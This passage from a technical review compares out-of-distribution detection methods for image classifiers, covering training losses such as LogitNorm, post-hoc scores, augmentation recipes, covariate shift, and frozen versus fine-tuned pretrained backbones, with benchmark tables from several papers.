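Changing the loss on the logits adds almost no computation to training. ELogitNorm has to compute the distance between every pair of class weight vectors, which takes about 0.5 billion operations for 1,000 classes and 512 features. These distances are needed only once per batch, so for a batch of 256 images they add less than 0.1% to the computation of a forward and backward pass through a ResNet-18. Ding and colleagues overestimate the overhead as 9% to 10% because they compare the 0.5 billion operations with the 5.4 billion needed for a single image.

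Memory could be a bigger problem. The published code computes the differences between all pairs of weight vectors at once. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, this produces two billion numbers, which take up about 8 GB. Computing the distances in smaller groups would avoid the problem.

Methods that process more images or generate outliers need much more computation. Rotation prediction turns each training image into four, and CSI adds contrastive training on top. VOS draws 10,000 candidate outliers per class, so its computation grows with the number of classes. In their ImageNet experiments, Zhang and colleagues could not run CSI on ImageNet-200 or ImageNet-1K, or VOS or NPOS on ImageNet-1K, with two 24 GB graphics cards. These limits were specific to their equipment and training plan, since Tao and colleagues had already used NPOS to fine-tune part of a pretrained network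 on ImageNet-1K.

A classifier is trained once but must score every new image. Zhang and colleagues timed each method on batches of 200 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. The MSP, the largest logit and ReAct added little to the network's usual running time. Rotation prediction, ASH, the nearest-neighbour score and CIDER could take orders of magnitude longer. ASH, a post-hoc method, needs no retraining but slows down every prediction, while a LogitNorm network with the MSP runs about as fast as an ordinary classifier. For a system that handles millions of images, LogitNorm could therefore need less computation overall, even with retraining included.

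The storage needed depends on the score. The nearest-neighbour score keeps the feature vectors of the training images, which take up about 100 MB for CIFAR-10 with 512 features and roughly 10 GB for the 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1K with 2,048 features. The Mahalanobis score keeps only the class means and the covariance matrix computed from these vectors, which take up about 25 MB for ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues warn that stored features make a system more vulnerable to attacks on the privacy of its training data.

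### Scores that clash with the loss

LogitNorm makes ID images differ from OOD images mainly in the length of their logit and feature vectors. The MSP and the energy score reflect this length, but the nearest-neighbour score removes it, so LogitNorm helps it less.

Scores that alter large feature values can do worse after retraining. Ding and colleagues report a severe drop in performance when they combined LogitNorm with ReAct, which caps such values, and they attribute it to the collapse of the features. Capping might do harm by shrinking the difference between ID and OOD images. For example, if a single feature carries most of the information and has a value of 6 for an ID image and 2 for an OOD image, a cap of 3 reduces the difference from 4 to 1. In an ordinary network, by contrast, OOD images often have the unusually large values, and capping them helps.

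ELogitNorm works with more scores, but not equally well with all of them. Ding and colleagues tested six, including GEN, which uses the whole set of class probabilities, and fDBD, which uses the distance to the decision boundaries. The changes in AUROC from cross-entropy to ELogitNorm, in points, were:

| Score | CIFAR-100: near-OOD | CIFAR-100: far-OOD | ImageNet-200: near-OOD | ImageNet-200: far-OOD |
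|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | −0.59 | +6.75 | −0.28 | +3.45 |
| Nearest neighbour | −0.06 | +0.44 | +1.16 | +2.92 |
| fDBD | −1.70 | +5.26 | +0.13 | 0.00 |
| GEN | −2.33 | +4.92 | −1.95 | +1.45 |
| ReAct | −2.73 | +4.65 | −3.31 | +0.79 |
| SCALE | −2.13 | +3.50 | −4.00 | +1.23 |

Near-OOD detection gets worse in ten of the twelve cases, most of all with ReAct and SCALE, which both change the feature values. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, all six scores improve.

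A developer can choose the score along with the loss, so the fairest comparison uses the best score for each network. On far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, the ordinary network does best with the nearest-neighbour score, at 82.40%, and ELogitNorm does best with fDBD, at 85.40%. That gain of 3.0 points is less than half of the 6.75 points measured with the MSP. On near-OOD images for ImageNet-200, ELogitNorm does worse than the ordinary network, at 83.33% against 84.84%. Choosing the best score on the test images inflates both networks' results in the same way.

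Other combinations of loss and score work well together. LCVD, which trains on averages of ten images, improved all six scores that Zhao and colleagues tried. An earlier example comes from *Why Should We Combine Training and Post-Training Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* by Papadopoulos, Shaikh and Rajati (2019), who fine-tuned networks with OECC, a variant of Outlier Exposure, and then applied either the Mahalanobis score or another post-hoc score based on Gram matrices. These matrices record how strongly the features in each layer vary together, and the score checks whether an image's values stay within the range seen in training.

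Fine-tuning lowered FPR95 in all 18 comparisons. With the Gram score, it fell from 14.3% to 1.7% with house numbers as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and from 18.6% to 12.8% with CIFAR-100 as ID and house numbers as OOD. Most other gains were small because detection was already close to perfect. The experiments included no near-OOD images of the kind in OpenOOD, and Papadopoulos and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis combination with OOD examples. The results show that training and scoring can complement each other on far-OOD images, but they don't establish that this is usual.

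### Does a more accurate classifier detect better?

Even among networks not trained for OOD detection, a given score works much better on some than on others. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 post-hoc methods on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet-1K but with different recipes. They used eight OOD sets, including the five usual near-OOD and far-OOD sets for ImageNet, two sets of small greyscale pictures, and artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

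Earlier researchers had often found that more accurate classifiers also detect OOD images better. In this study, detection improved with ID accuracy only up to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it, where detection declined slightly. Many of the less accurate networks had been trained on images altered to fool them, which reduces accuracy, so the improvement below 76.19% may reflect this training more than accuracy itself.

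A few of the networks show how little accuracy reveals. The AUROC is the average over all 21 scores and eight test sets, and all figures are percentages:

| Training | ID accuracy | ECE | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.90 | 3.50 | 88.90 |
| AugMix | 77.63 | 1.88 | 89.72 |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 77.37 | 6.53 | 79.02 |
| MixUp | 77.55 | 20.40 | 84.13 |
| CutMix | 78.62 | 18.79 | 79.65 |
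| TorchVision 2 | 80.92 | 41.27 | 74.33 |

AugMix blends each photograph with altered copies of itself. MixUp blends two photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one photograph into another. The TorchVision 2 recipe combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing and other techniques. It produced the most accurate of the 56 networks but one of the worst detectors on average. The AugMix network and the one trained with the supervised contrastive loss are almost equally accurate, yet their average AUROCs differ by more than ten points. The average includes many scores that were not designed for contrastive features, so it does not show how well the contrastive network does with a suitable distance score.

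Calibration does not predict detection reliably either. The rank correlation between the ECE and the AUROC was only −0.17, and most of it came from the networks trained on altered images.

#### How mistakes affect the scores

The rise at low accuracy may occur because some scores give similar values to difficult ID images and OOD ones. Krumpl and colleagues therefore computed the AUROC separately for ID images that the network had labelled correctly and incorrectly. The averages were 90.72% and 67.70% with the MSP, and 89.13% and 83.96% with the nearest-neighbour score. With Gram matrices, both were about 89.7%.

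These figures also show how far a loss of ID accuracy can affect detection. The overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two,

$$\text{AUROC} = a\,A_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{incorrect}}$$

where $a$ is the ID accuracy. If nothing else changes, one point less accuracy costs 0.23 points of AUROC with the MSP, 0.05 with the nearest-neighbour score and practically nothing with Gram matrices. The usual accuracy losses in OpenOOD are therefore too small to affect detection much in this way.

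#### Specialised and robust scores

The fall at high accuracy comes mostly from scores that depend on particular feature values. Krumpl and colleagues measured how much each factor contributed to the variation in AUROC. The kind of OOD image explained 34%, the recipe alone 10% and the score alone 7%. The interaction of recipe and score explained another 21%, meaning that some scores suit some networks and not others. The interaction's share rose to about a third when they excluded the near-OOD sets, on which most scores do poorly.

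ReAct is an extreme case. On nature photographs, its FPR95 was 16.75% with the standard network, 40.46% with MixUp, 58.51% with CutMix and 88.55% with TorchVision 2. These recipes made the features smaller and less varied, which left few large values for ReAct to cap. TorchVision 2 also produced more than a hundred times as many near-zero values. The largest logit's FPR95 also rose, from 30.62% to 77.52%.

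Performance dropped less with scores based on distances or feature statistics. Compared with the standard network, the average AUROC over all recipes was only 1.7 points lower for Gram matrices and 2.2 points lower for fDBD. SCALE still had the best average rank, but its results varied more. Krumpl and colleagues recommend distance or statistical scores for networks with unusual training. They rate Gram matrices highly, but that score is among the worst in OpenOOD v1.5. Their implementation is closer to the original method, and their extra test sets may also favour a score that uses early layers.

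None of the 56 recipes was designed for OOD detection, so the study does not test LogitNorm or Outlier Exposure. But confidence enhancement often changes the same properties of the features. Many papers also report gains over post-hoc scores on a single standard network, and ReAct's results suggest that the outcome of such a comparison may depend as much on the network as on the score.

### Plain augmentation as a rival

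Changing the training recipe can improve a score as well as spoil it. Zhang and colleagues tested six kinds of image augmentation, none of them designed for OOD detection. The best result came from AugMix with the ASH score. On ImageNet-1K, AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.17% to 82.16% and its far-OOD AUROC from 95.74% to 96.05%. ID accuracy also rose, from 76.18% to 77.63%.

No confidence enhancement method in OpenOOD v1.5 comes close to this on ImageNet-1K. The best near-OOD result among them is 76.52%, from rotation prediction. ELogitNorm with the MSP reaches 76.88%. AugMix adds only 1.5 points with the MSP, so most of its benefit depends on using the right score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on varied images makes the network rely on features that belong to the class rather than accidental patterns that OOD images may share.

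The result comes from only one network. Krumpl and colleagues list an AugMix network with exactly the same accuracy, trained for 180 epochs. If the two are the same, long training may account for part of the gain. On ImageNet-200, AugMix raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC by only 0.5 points, and the other five augmentations lowered it. The effect of RegMixup, one of these five, again depended on the score. It raised the MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 83.34% to 84.13% but lowered ASH's from 82.38% to 79.38%.

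### Familiar classes in changed conditions

So far, "familiar" has meant images from the same source as the training data. In *covariate shift*, the classes stay the same but the images look different. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs of dogs might receive a blurred photograph or a drawing of a dog. A detector that rejects everything unusual will reject these images too.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding shifted images to the ID test images while keeping the OOD images the same. The shifted images were photographs with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise and blur (ImageNet-C), drawings and other artistic versions (ImageNet-R), and newly collected photographs of the same classes (ImageNet-V2). For most methods, the near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell by more than ten points. With the MSP, it fell from 76.02% to 60.79%.

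The drop is large because the shifted images often score lower than the near-OOD photographs. About 50,000 shifted images were added to the 45,000 ordinary ones, so a combined AUROC of 60.79% implies that the MSP's AUROC on the shifted images alone is about 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Near-OOD photographs are clear pictures of objects that resemble the training classes, so an ordinary network can easily be more confident about them than about a sketch of a dog.

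The AUROC of MOS, which sorts the classes into broad groups with an "others" category in each, fell less, from 72.85% to 66.17%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the two levels of classes. Suppose a blurred dog gets a probability of 0.18 for each of five breeds and 0.10 for "others" in the animal group. The MSP would be low, at 0.18, but MOS uses only the probability of "others", which is also low, and so accepts the image. The same tolerance may explain why MOS does worse than the MSP in the ordinary near-OOD test, since an animal outside the training classes also looks like an animal.

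With SHE, a post-hoc score that compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, AugMix also raised near-OOD AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66%, which is better than MOS.

Retraining with the losses from earlier sections does not solve the problem. Ding and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ImageNet-200 with the MSP, and the AUROCs in percent were:

| Training | Near-OOD: standard | Near-OOD: with shifted images | Far-OOD: standard | Far-OOD: with shifted images |
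|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 83.34 | 54.35 | 90.13 | 66.11 |
| LogitNorm | 82.66 | 51.92 | 93.04 | 72.42 |
| ELogitNorm | 83.06 | 52.29 | 93.58 | 73.62 |
| Outlier Exposure | 84.84 | 56.58 | 89.02 | 60.80 |

The drop is larger than on ImageNet-1K, probably because ImageNet-R covers exactly these 200 classes and its pictures outnumber the ordinary photographs. ELogitNorm keeps a clear advantage on far-OOD images. Outlier Exposure keeps a small advantage on near-OOD images, but no network does much better than guessing on them.

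Zhang and colleagues consider it a fault to reject shifted images, because a person would still recognise what they show and rejection discards any correct label the network would have given. However, the ordinary ImageNet-1K network labelled only 54.35% of the combined test set correctly, which implies that it was right on only about a third of the shifted images. If a wrong label is dangerous, rejecting most shifted images may be better. A developer who wants the classifier to cope with bad weather or a new camera needs both a network that recognises such images and a score that accepts them.

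## Fine-tuning compared with frozen large pretrained models

A developer can also skip retraining and apply a simple score, such as the nearest-neighbour score, to the features of a network that someone else has trained on a very large image collection. That network had to represent far more than the developer's classes, so its features may retain details that a classifier trained only on those classes would lose.

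Developers can adapt such a pretrained network, or *backbone*, to different degrees:

- A *frozen backbone* keeps all its weights, and the score works directly on its features.
- A *linear probe* adds one trained layer that turns the frozen features into class logits. This makes the MSP and the energy score available but leaves the features, and hence the nearest-neighbour score, unchanged.
- *Parameter-efficient tuning* trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the backbone as it is.
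- *Full fine-tuning* continues to train every weight on the ID images.

Most of the backbones below are *vision transformers* (ViTs), networks that cut an image into patches and relate each patch to all the others. The DINO series learns from unlabelled images. CLIP learns from 400 million captioned images to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so it can classify an image by comparing its vector with those of the class names, without any training images from those classes (*zero-shot* classification).

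### Early results

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned all the weights of vision transformers on CIFAR-100. The transformers had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with about 21,000 classes. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the best network had an AUROC of 96.2% with a Mahalanobis score and 92.1% with the MSP. The best earlier result they cite was 85%. A large ResNet with the same pretraining and about the same ID accuracy reached only 90.1%, so the architecture mattered as well as the pretraining.

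Some of the remaining errors come from the datasets. CIFAR-10's "automobile" class includes vans, which are labelled "bus" in CIFAR-100, and one CIFAR-10 image labelled "cat" shows a fox.

Fort and colleagues also gave the detector a few examples of the OOD classes. They used a linear layer with one output for each ID class and one for each OOD class, instead of the uniform target of Outlier Exposure, and took the total probability of the ID classes as the score. With one picture of each CIFAR-10 class, the AUROC was 98.7% on features fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 and 88.7% on frozen ones. With 100 pictures per class, the figures were 99.7% and 97.7%. The examples come from the same classes the detector has to reject, so the task is close to ordinary classification. But the backbone is the same in both cases, and fine-tuning clearly helps when examples are scarce.

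The only information zero-shot CLIP needed about the OOD classes was their names. When it compared each image with the CIFAR-100 class names alone, its AUROC was 69.5%, lower than the 75% to 78% that small ordinary networks reach with the MSP. Adding the names of the ten OOD classes, from CIFAR-10, raised the AUROC to 94.7%, but developers rarely have a complete list of what might turn up.

For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared three ImageNet-1K classifiers of the same size and architecture: a network trained with labels on ImageNet-1K, zero-shot CLIP, and a linear probe on DINOv2. They used only the MSP and the largest logit as scores, because most others do not work with zero-shot CLIP. The DINOv2 probe beat the supervised network in ID accuracy and in every OOD test, including those with blurred or redrawn images of familiar classes. CLIP was much better than the supervised network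 on far-OOD images but had mixed results on near-OOD images. Neither pretrained model was fine-tuned, so the comparison shows the value of large-scale pretraining but not whether fine-tuning would add to it.

### Frozen features without labels

Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) make the strongest case for keeping the backbone frozen, in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They tested six vision backbones and four language models in 59 pairings of a model with a detection task. The vision backbones were the small, base and large DINOv3 models, one DINOv1 and one DINOv2 network, and a ViT pretrained with labels. The image datasets included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, house numbers, photographs of faces, and ImageNet-200 with OpenOOD's near-OOD test sets.

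"Label-free" means that the detectors are trained on ID images without class labels. Someone still has to decide which images count as ID, and a system that also predicts classes still needs labels to train its classifier. Barkley and colleagues also used one pair of datasets, house numbers and faces, to choose a setting for one detector, and they kept that setting for all the other tasks.

Their *global* detector is the Mahalanobis score from SSD, with a single cluster for all the ID features. This can fail when the features form several clusters. If cats and dogs lie on opposite sides of the centre, a fox halfway between them is closer to the centre than either. With labels, the detector could measure the distance to each class separately.

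The *local* detector, ReSCOPED, examines how the density of ID features changes around each point. It trains a small diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from feature vectors. In doing so, the model estimates $s(z)$, the gradient of the logarithm of the density at $z$. ReSCOPED then compares the squared length of this gradient with the curvature $\kappa$ at the same point:

$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert s(z) \rVert^2}{\kappa(z)}, \qquad \kappa(z) = -\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\nabla s(z)\bigr)$$

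For a standard Gaussian with $d$ features, $s(z) = -z$ and $\kappa = d$, so $T = \lVert z \rVert^2/d$. With 1,024 features, a typical vector has a length of about 32, so $T$ is about 1. A vector of length 40 has a $T$ of 1.56, and the centre has a $T$ of 0. Both values are suspicious because almost no vectors have lengths near 40 or 0, even though the centre is the densest point. Real features are not Gaussian and their usual $T$ may differ from 1, so ReSCOPED records $T$ for the training images and rejects new images whose $T$ is rare among them.

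The AUROCs of the three DINOv3 sizes on near-OOD images, in percent, were:

| Frozen backbone | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD: global | CIFAR-10 as ID, CIFAR-100 as OOD: local | ImageNet-200 as ID: global | ImageNet-200 as ID: local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 86.4 | 86.4 | 70.7 | 61.4 |
| DINOv3 base | 92.3 | 91.9 | 79.7 | 83.4 |
| DINOv3 large | 97.0 | 96.9 | 88.7 | 88.2 |

On ImageNet-200, the gap between the detectors shrinks from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then 0.5. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector hardly matters with a strong enough backbone. They find the same pattern in language models, where the gap on a film-review task falls from 17.5 points with the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.2 with the largest.

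This evidence covers only two detectors. They performed almost equally on the CIFAR pair, even with the small backbone, and on ImageNet-200 the better detector changed with backbone size. Larger or newer backbones were not always better. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the global detector's AUROC fell from 99.7% with the small DINOv3 to 98.3% with the large one. On CIFAR-100 images, the DINOv2 network scored 95.2% and the DINOv3 network of the same size scored 92.3%.

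The size of the backbone also determines whether it beats a conventional classifier. On the same ImageNet-200 test sets, the ResNet-18 networks in OpenOOD had near-OOD AUROCs of 83.3% with the MSP and 84.8% after Outlier Exposure. The large DINOv3 did better than both, but it has roughly 25 times as many parameters as a ResNet-18. The small DINOv3 scored 12.6 points lower than the ResNet-18 without Outlier Exposure.

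A fine-tuned network can still outperform a larger frozen one. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, ReSCOPED on the large frozen DINOv3 reached 94.3%, while Fort and colleagues had reached 96.2% five years earlier by fine-tuning a smaller network. Barkley and colleagues describe the ReSCOPED result as closely matching fine-tuned models. With the datasets swapped, the fine-tuned network scored 98.5% and ReSCOPED 97.0%.

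The two papers tested similar backbones. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the frozen ViT pretrained with labels had an AUROC of 86.9% with the global detector. Fort and colleagues fully fine-tuned a ViT of the same design and reached 98.4%. Part of the difference comes from the score, because Fort and colleagues used labels to fit a separate centre for each class. Barkley and colleagues did not fine-tune DINOv3, so how much fine-tuning would improve its results is unknown.

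### Where adapting the model helped

Tuning a few parameters can improve out-of-distribution detection without changing the backbone. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, adapted CLIP using 16 images per class. One approach, *prompt learning*, replaces the words "a photo of a" in front of each class name with vectors learned in training. This changes the text vectors to which CLIP compares each image, but not the image features. Another, an *adaptor*, compares each image with stored features of the training images as well as with the text vectors.

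Their main score, maximum concept matching (MCM), is the highest softmax probability computed from the similarities $s_k$ between a picture and the class names:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

With CLIP's usual temperature this is the MSP, but MCM allows a different temperature that suits detection better.

On Caltech-101, a dataset of about a hundred varied kinds of object, untuned CLIP had an average FPR95 of 38.0% with the highest similarity as the score and 15.3% with MCM. Prompt learning lowered the MCM figure to 5.0%, and an untrained adaptor that only stores the 16 images per class lowered it to 6.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having some ID images for comparison, and training lowered FPR95 by only about one more percentage point. The choice of score mattered more than the tuning method. With a smaller CLIP tuned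 by prompt learning, FPR95 was 26.4% with the MSP and 6.2% with MCM.

On ImageNet-1K, prompt learning brought FPR95 to 37.7%, practically the same as the 38.2% of a larger, untuned CLIP. The OOD images were plants, scenes and textures, so these results provide little evidence about near-OOD detection.

Full fine-tuning can make a strong backbone worse at OOD detection. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested frozen DINOv2 with the nearest-neighbour score and ImageNet-1K as ID, and its average FPR95 was 29.3%. When they fine-tuned it on ImageNet-1K in the ordinary way, detection got worse on three of the four OOD test sets. They suspect that the network lost some of its general knowledge.

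Their own method, MoFE, limits this damage by sorting the 1,000 classes into groups and giving each group its own copy of the network's last block. It trains a small layer to send each image to the right copy. Each copy also learns to recognise images from outside its group, much like the "others" categories in MOS. A second component blends training images, less strongly for classes that the network already recognises well.

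Separately, the two components lowered FPR95 from 29.3% to 22.6% and 23.9%, and together they lowered it to 17.0%. Like LogitNorm, the blending worked only when vector length was controlled, in this case by a penalty that stopped the feature vectors from growing longer. Without the penalty, FPR95 was 30.4%, worse than with the frozen network.

MoFE's gain on Places, one of the four test sets, is hard to interpret. At the usual threshold, MoFE accepts 24.3% of the images, compared with 43.3% for the nearest-neighbour baseline. But more than half of the Places images that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected contain objects from ImageNet's classes. If their sample is representative, MoFE must reject many images that contain such objects. The improvement on nature photographs, from 5.7% to 2.7%, is smaller but more trustworthy, since few of those photographs show an ImageNet class.

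### Has the backbone already seen the OOD classes?

The pretraining data for a backbone trained on a huge collection probably includes most everyday objects, including those in the OOD test sets. Fort and colleagues' networks, for example, were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has labelled pictures of animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. The networks had therefore learned to recognise such objects before being tested on them as OOD inputs. The 980 classes of SSB-hard also come from ImageNet-21k. OpenOOD forbids auxiliary outliers from sharing classes with the test images, but it does not apply this rule to pretraining data.

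Under the usual definition, it is fair to test a pretrained model on OOD images of things it saw in pretraining. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, define an OOD image for CLIP as one that belongs to none of the classes the user has named, whatever CLIP saw in pretraining. Ming and Li define it in the same way. This definition suits a food classifier that receives selfies, because the model in actual use will also have seen many faces in pretraining. It suits a medical system less well if the concern is a disease that nobody has photographed before. A test with everyday objects may then greatly overstate how well the system will work.

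None of these papers measured how much of the detection performance comes from such exposure. Fort and colleagues compared a ViT pretrained with labels to one pretrained without labels, using DINO. The two had nearly the same ID accuracy on CIFAR-100, but with CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset, the AUROC was 93.1% for the ViT pretrained with labels and 88.8% for the DINO one. This gap is consistent with a benefit from learning the names of the OOD classes, but labels may also improve features in other ways, and the DINO network had probably seen fewer images. A direct test would be to pretrain the same network twice, once with the future OOD classes and once without.

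### Medical images

A general-purpose backbone may have seen too few specialised images to tell them apart. This could explain why frozen DINOv2 performed poorly on withheld classes in Yang, Kar and colleagues' experiments with teacher-guided training.

A backbone pretrained on medical images can help, but the choice of score still matters. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used frozen models pretrained on microscope slides of tissue, with the two most common types of lung cancer as the ID classes. It compared a new training-free method, ZIO, with 40 existing detection methods on the same frozen features. For each class, ZIO averages the vector of a text description with that of a single example slide. It then scores a new slide by its highest similarity to any of these averages.

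With breast cancer as OOD, the AUROC was 78.1% for the MSP, 75.9% for LogitNorm, 83.9% for CIDER, 85.6% for Outlier Exposure, 93.6% for the Mahalanobis score and 95.5% for ZIO. The differences were larger for other lung conditions. On two groups of non-cancerous lung tissue, the Mahalanobis score reached 72% and 74%, and ZIO reached about 97% on both. On rare lung cancers, the two detectors reached 80% and 87% respectively. At least for these models, the choice of detector still matters when the backbone is good.

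However, the comparison puts the trained methods at a disadvantage. For these methods, Kahya and colleagues added a ResNet-18 on top of the frozen features, but its convolutions are designed for images, where neighbouring values are related, unlike those in a feature vector. The outliers for Outlier Exposure all came from a single type of kidney cancer. The trained methods also changed only the added network, so the study does not show what fine-tuning the backbone would achieve.

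### What a fair test would hold equal

Comparisons between frozen and fine-tuned models often vary several things at once. When Barkley and colleagues compared a frozen DINOv3 with Fort and colleagues' networks, they also changed the model's size, its pretraining images and the detection score. A fair test would compare four versions of the same backbone: frozen, with a few parameters tuned, fully fine-tuned with cross-entropy, and fully fine-tuned with a loss such as LogitNorm or Outlier Exposure. All four would use the same ID images at the same resolution, and the same information about OOD images.

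Each version should also use the score that works best for it on separate validation images. In Zhao and colleagues' tests with DINOv2, the average FPR95 was 48.1% with the MSP and 28.3% with the nearest-neighbour score, so using the same score for both versions could by itself determine the result. The frozen version would need a linear probe so that the test could compare ID accuracy too. The use of labels should also be controlled, because a Mahalanobis score that uses them to compute one centre per class has an advantage over one with a single centre for all the images.

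The result may depend on the backbone, so the test would have to cover several. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) evaluates 54 models with nine types of architecture and six kinds of pretraining. Its separate comparison of model sizes includes a ViT trained with CLIP and a ViT of the same size fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K after CLIP training. These two models are close to the matched pair that a fair test needs. The OOD images should include near-OOD classes that can be shown to be absent from the pretraining data, such as objects first photographed after the data was collected.
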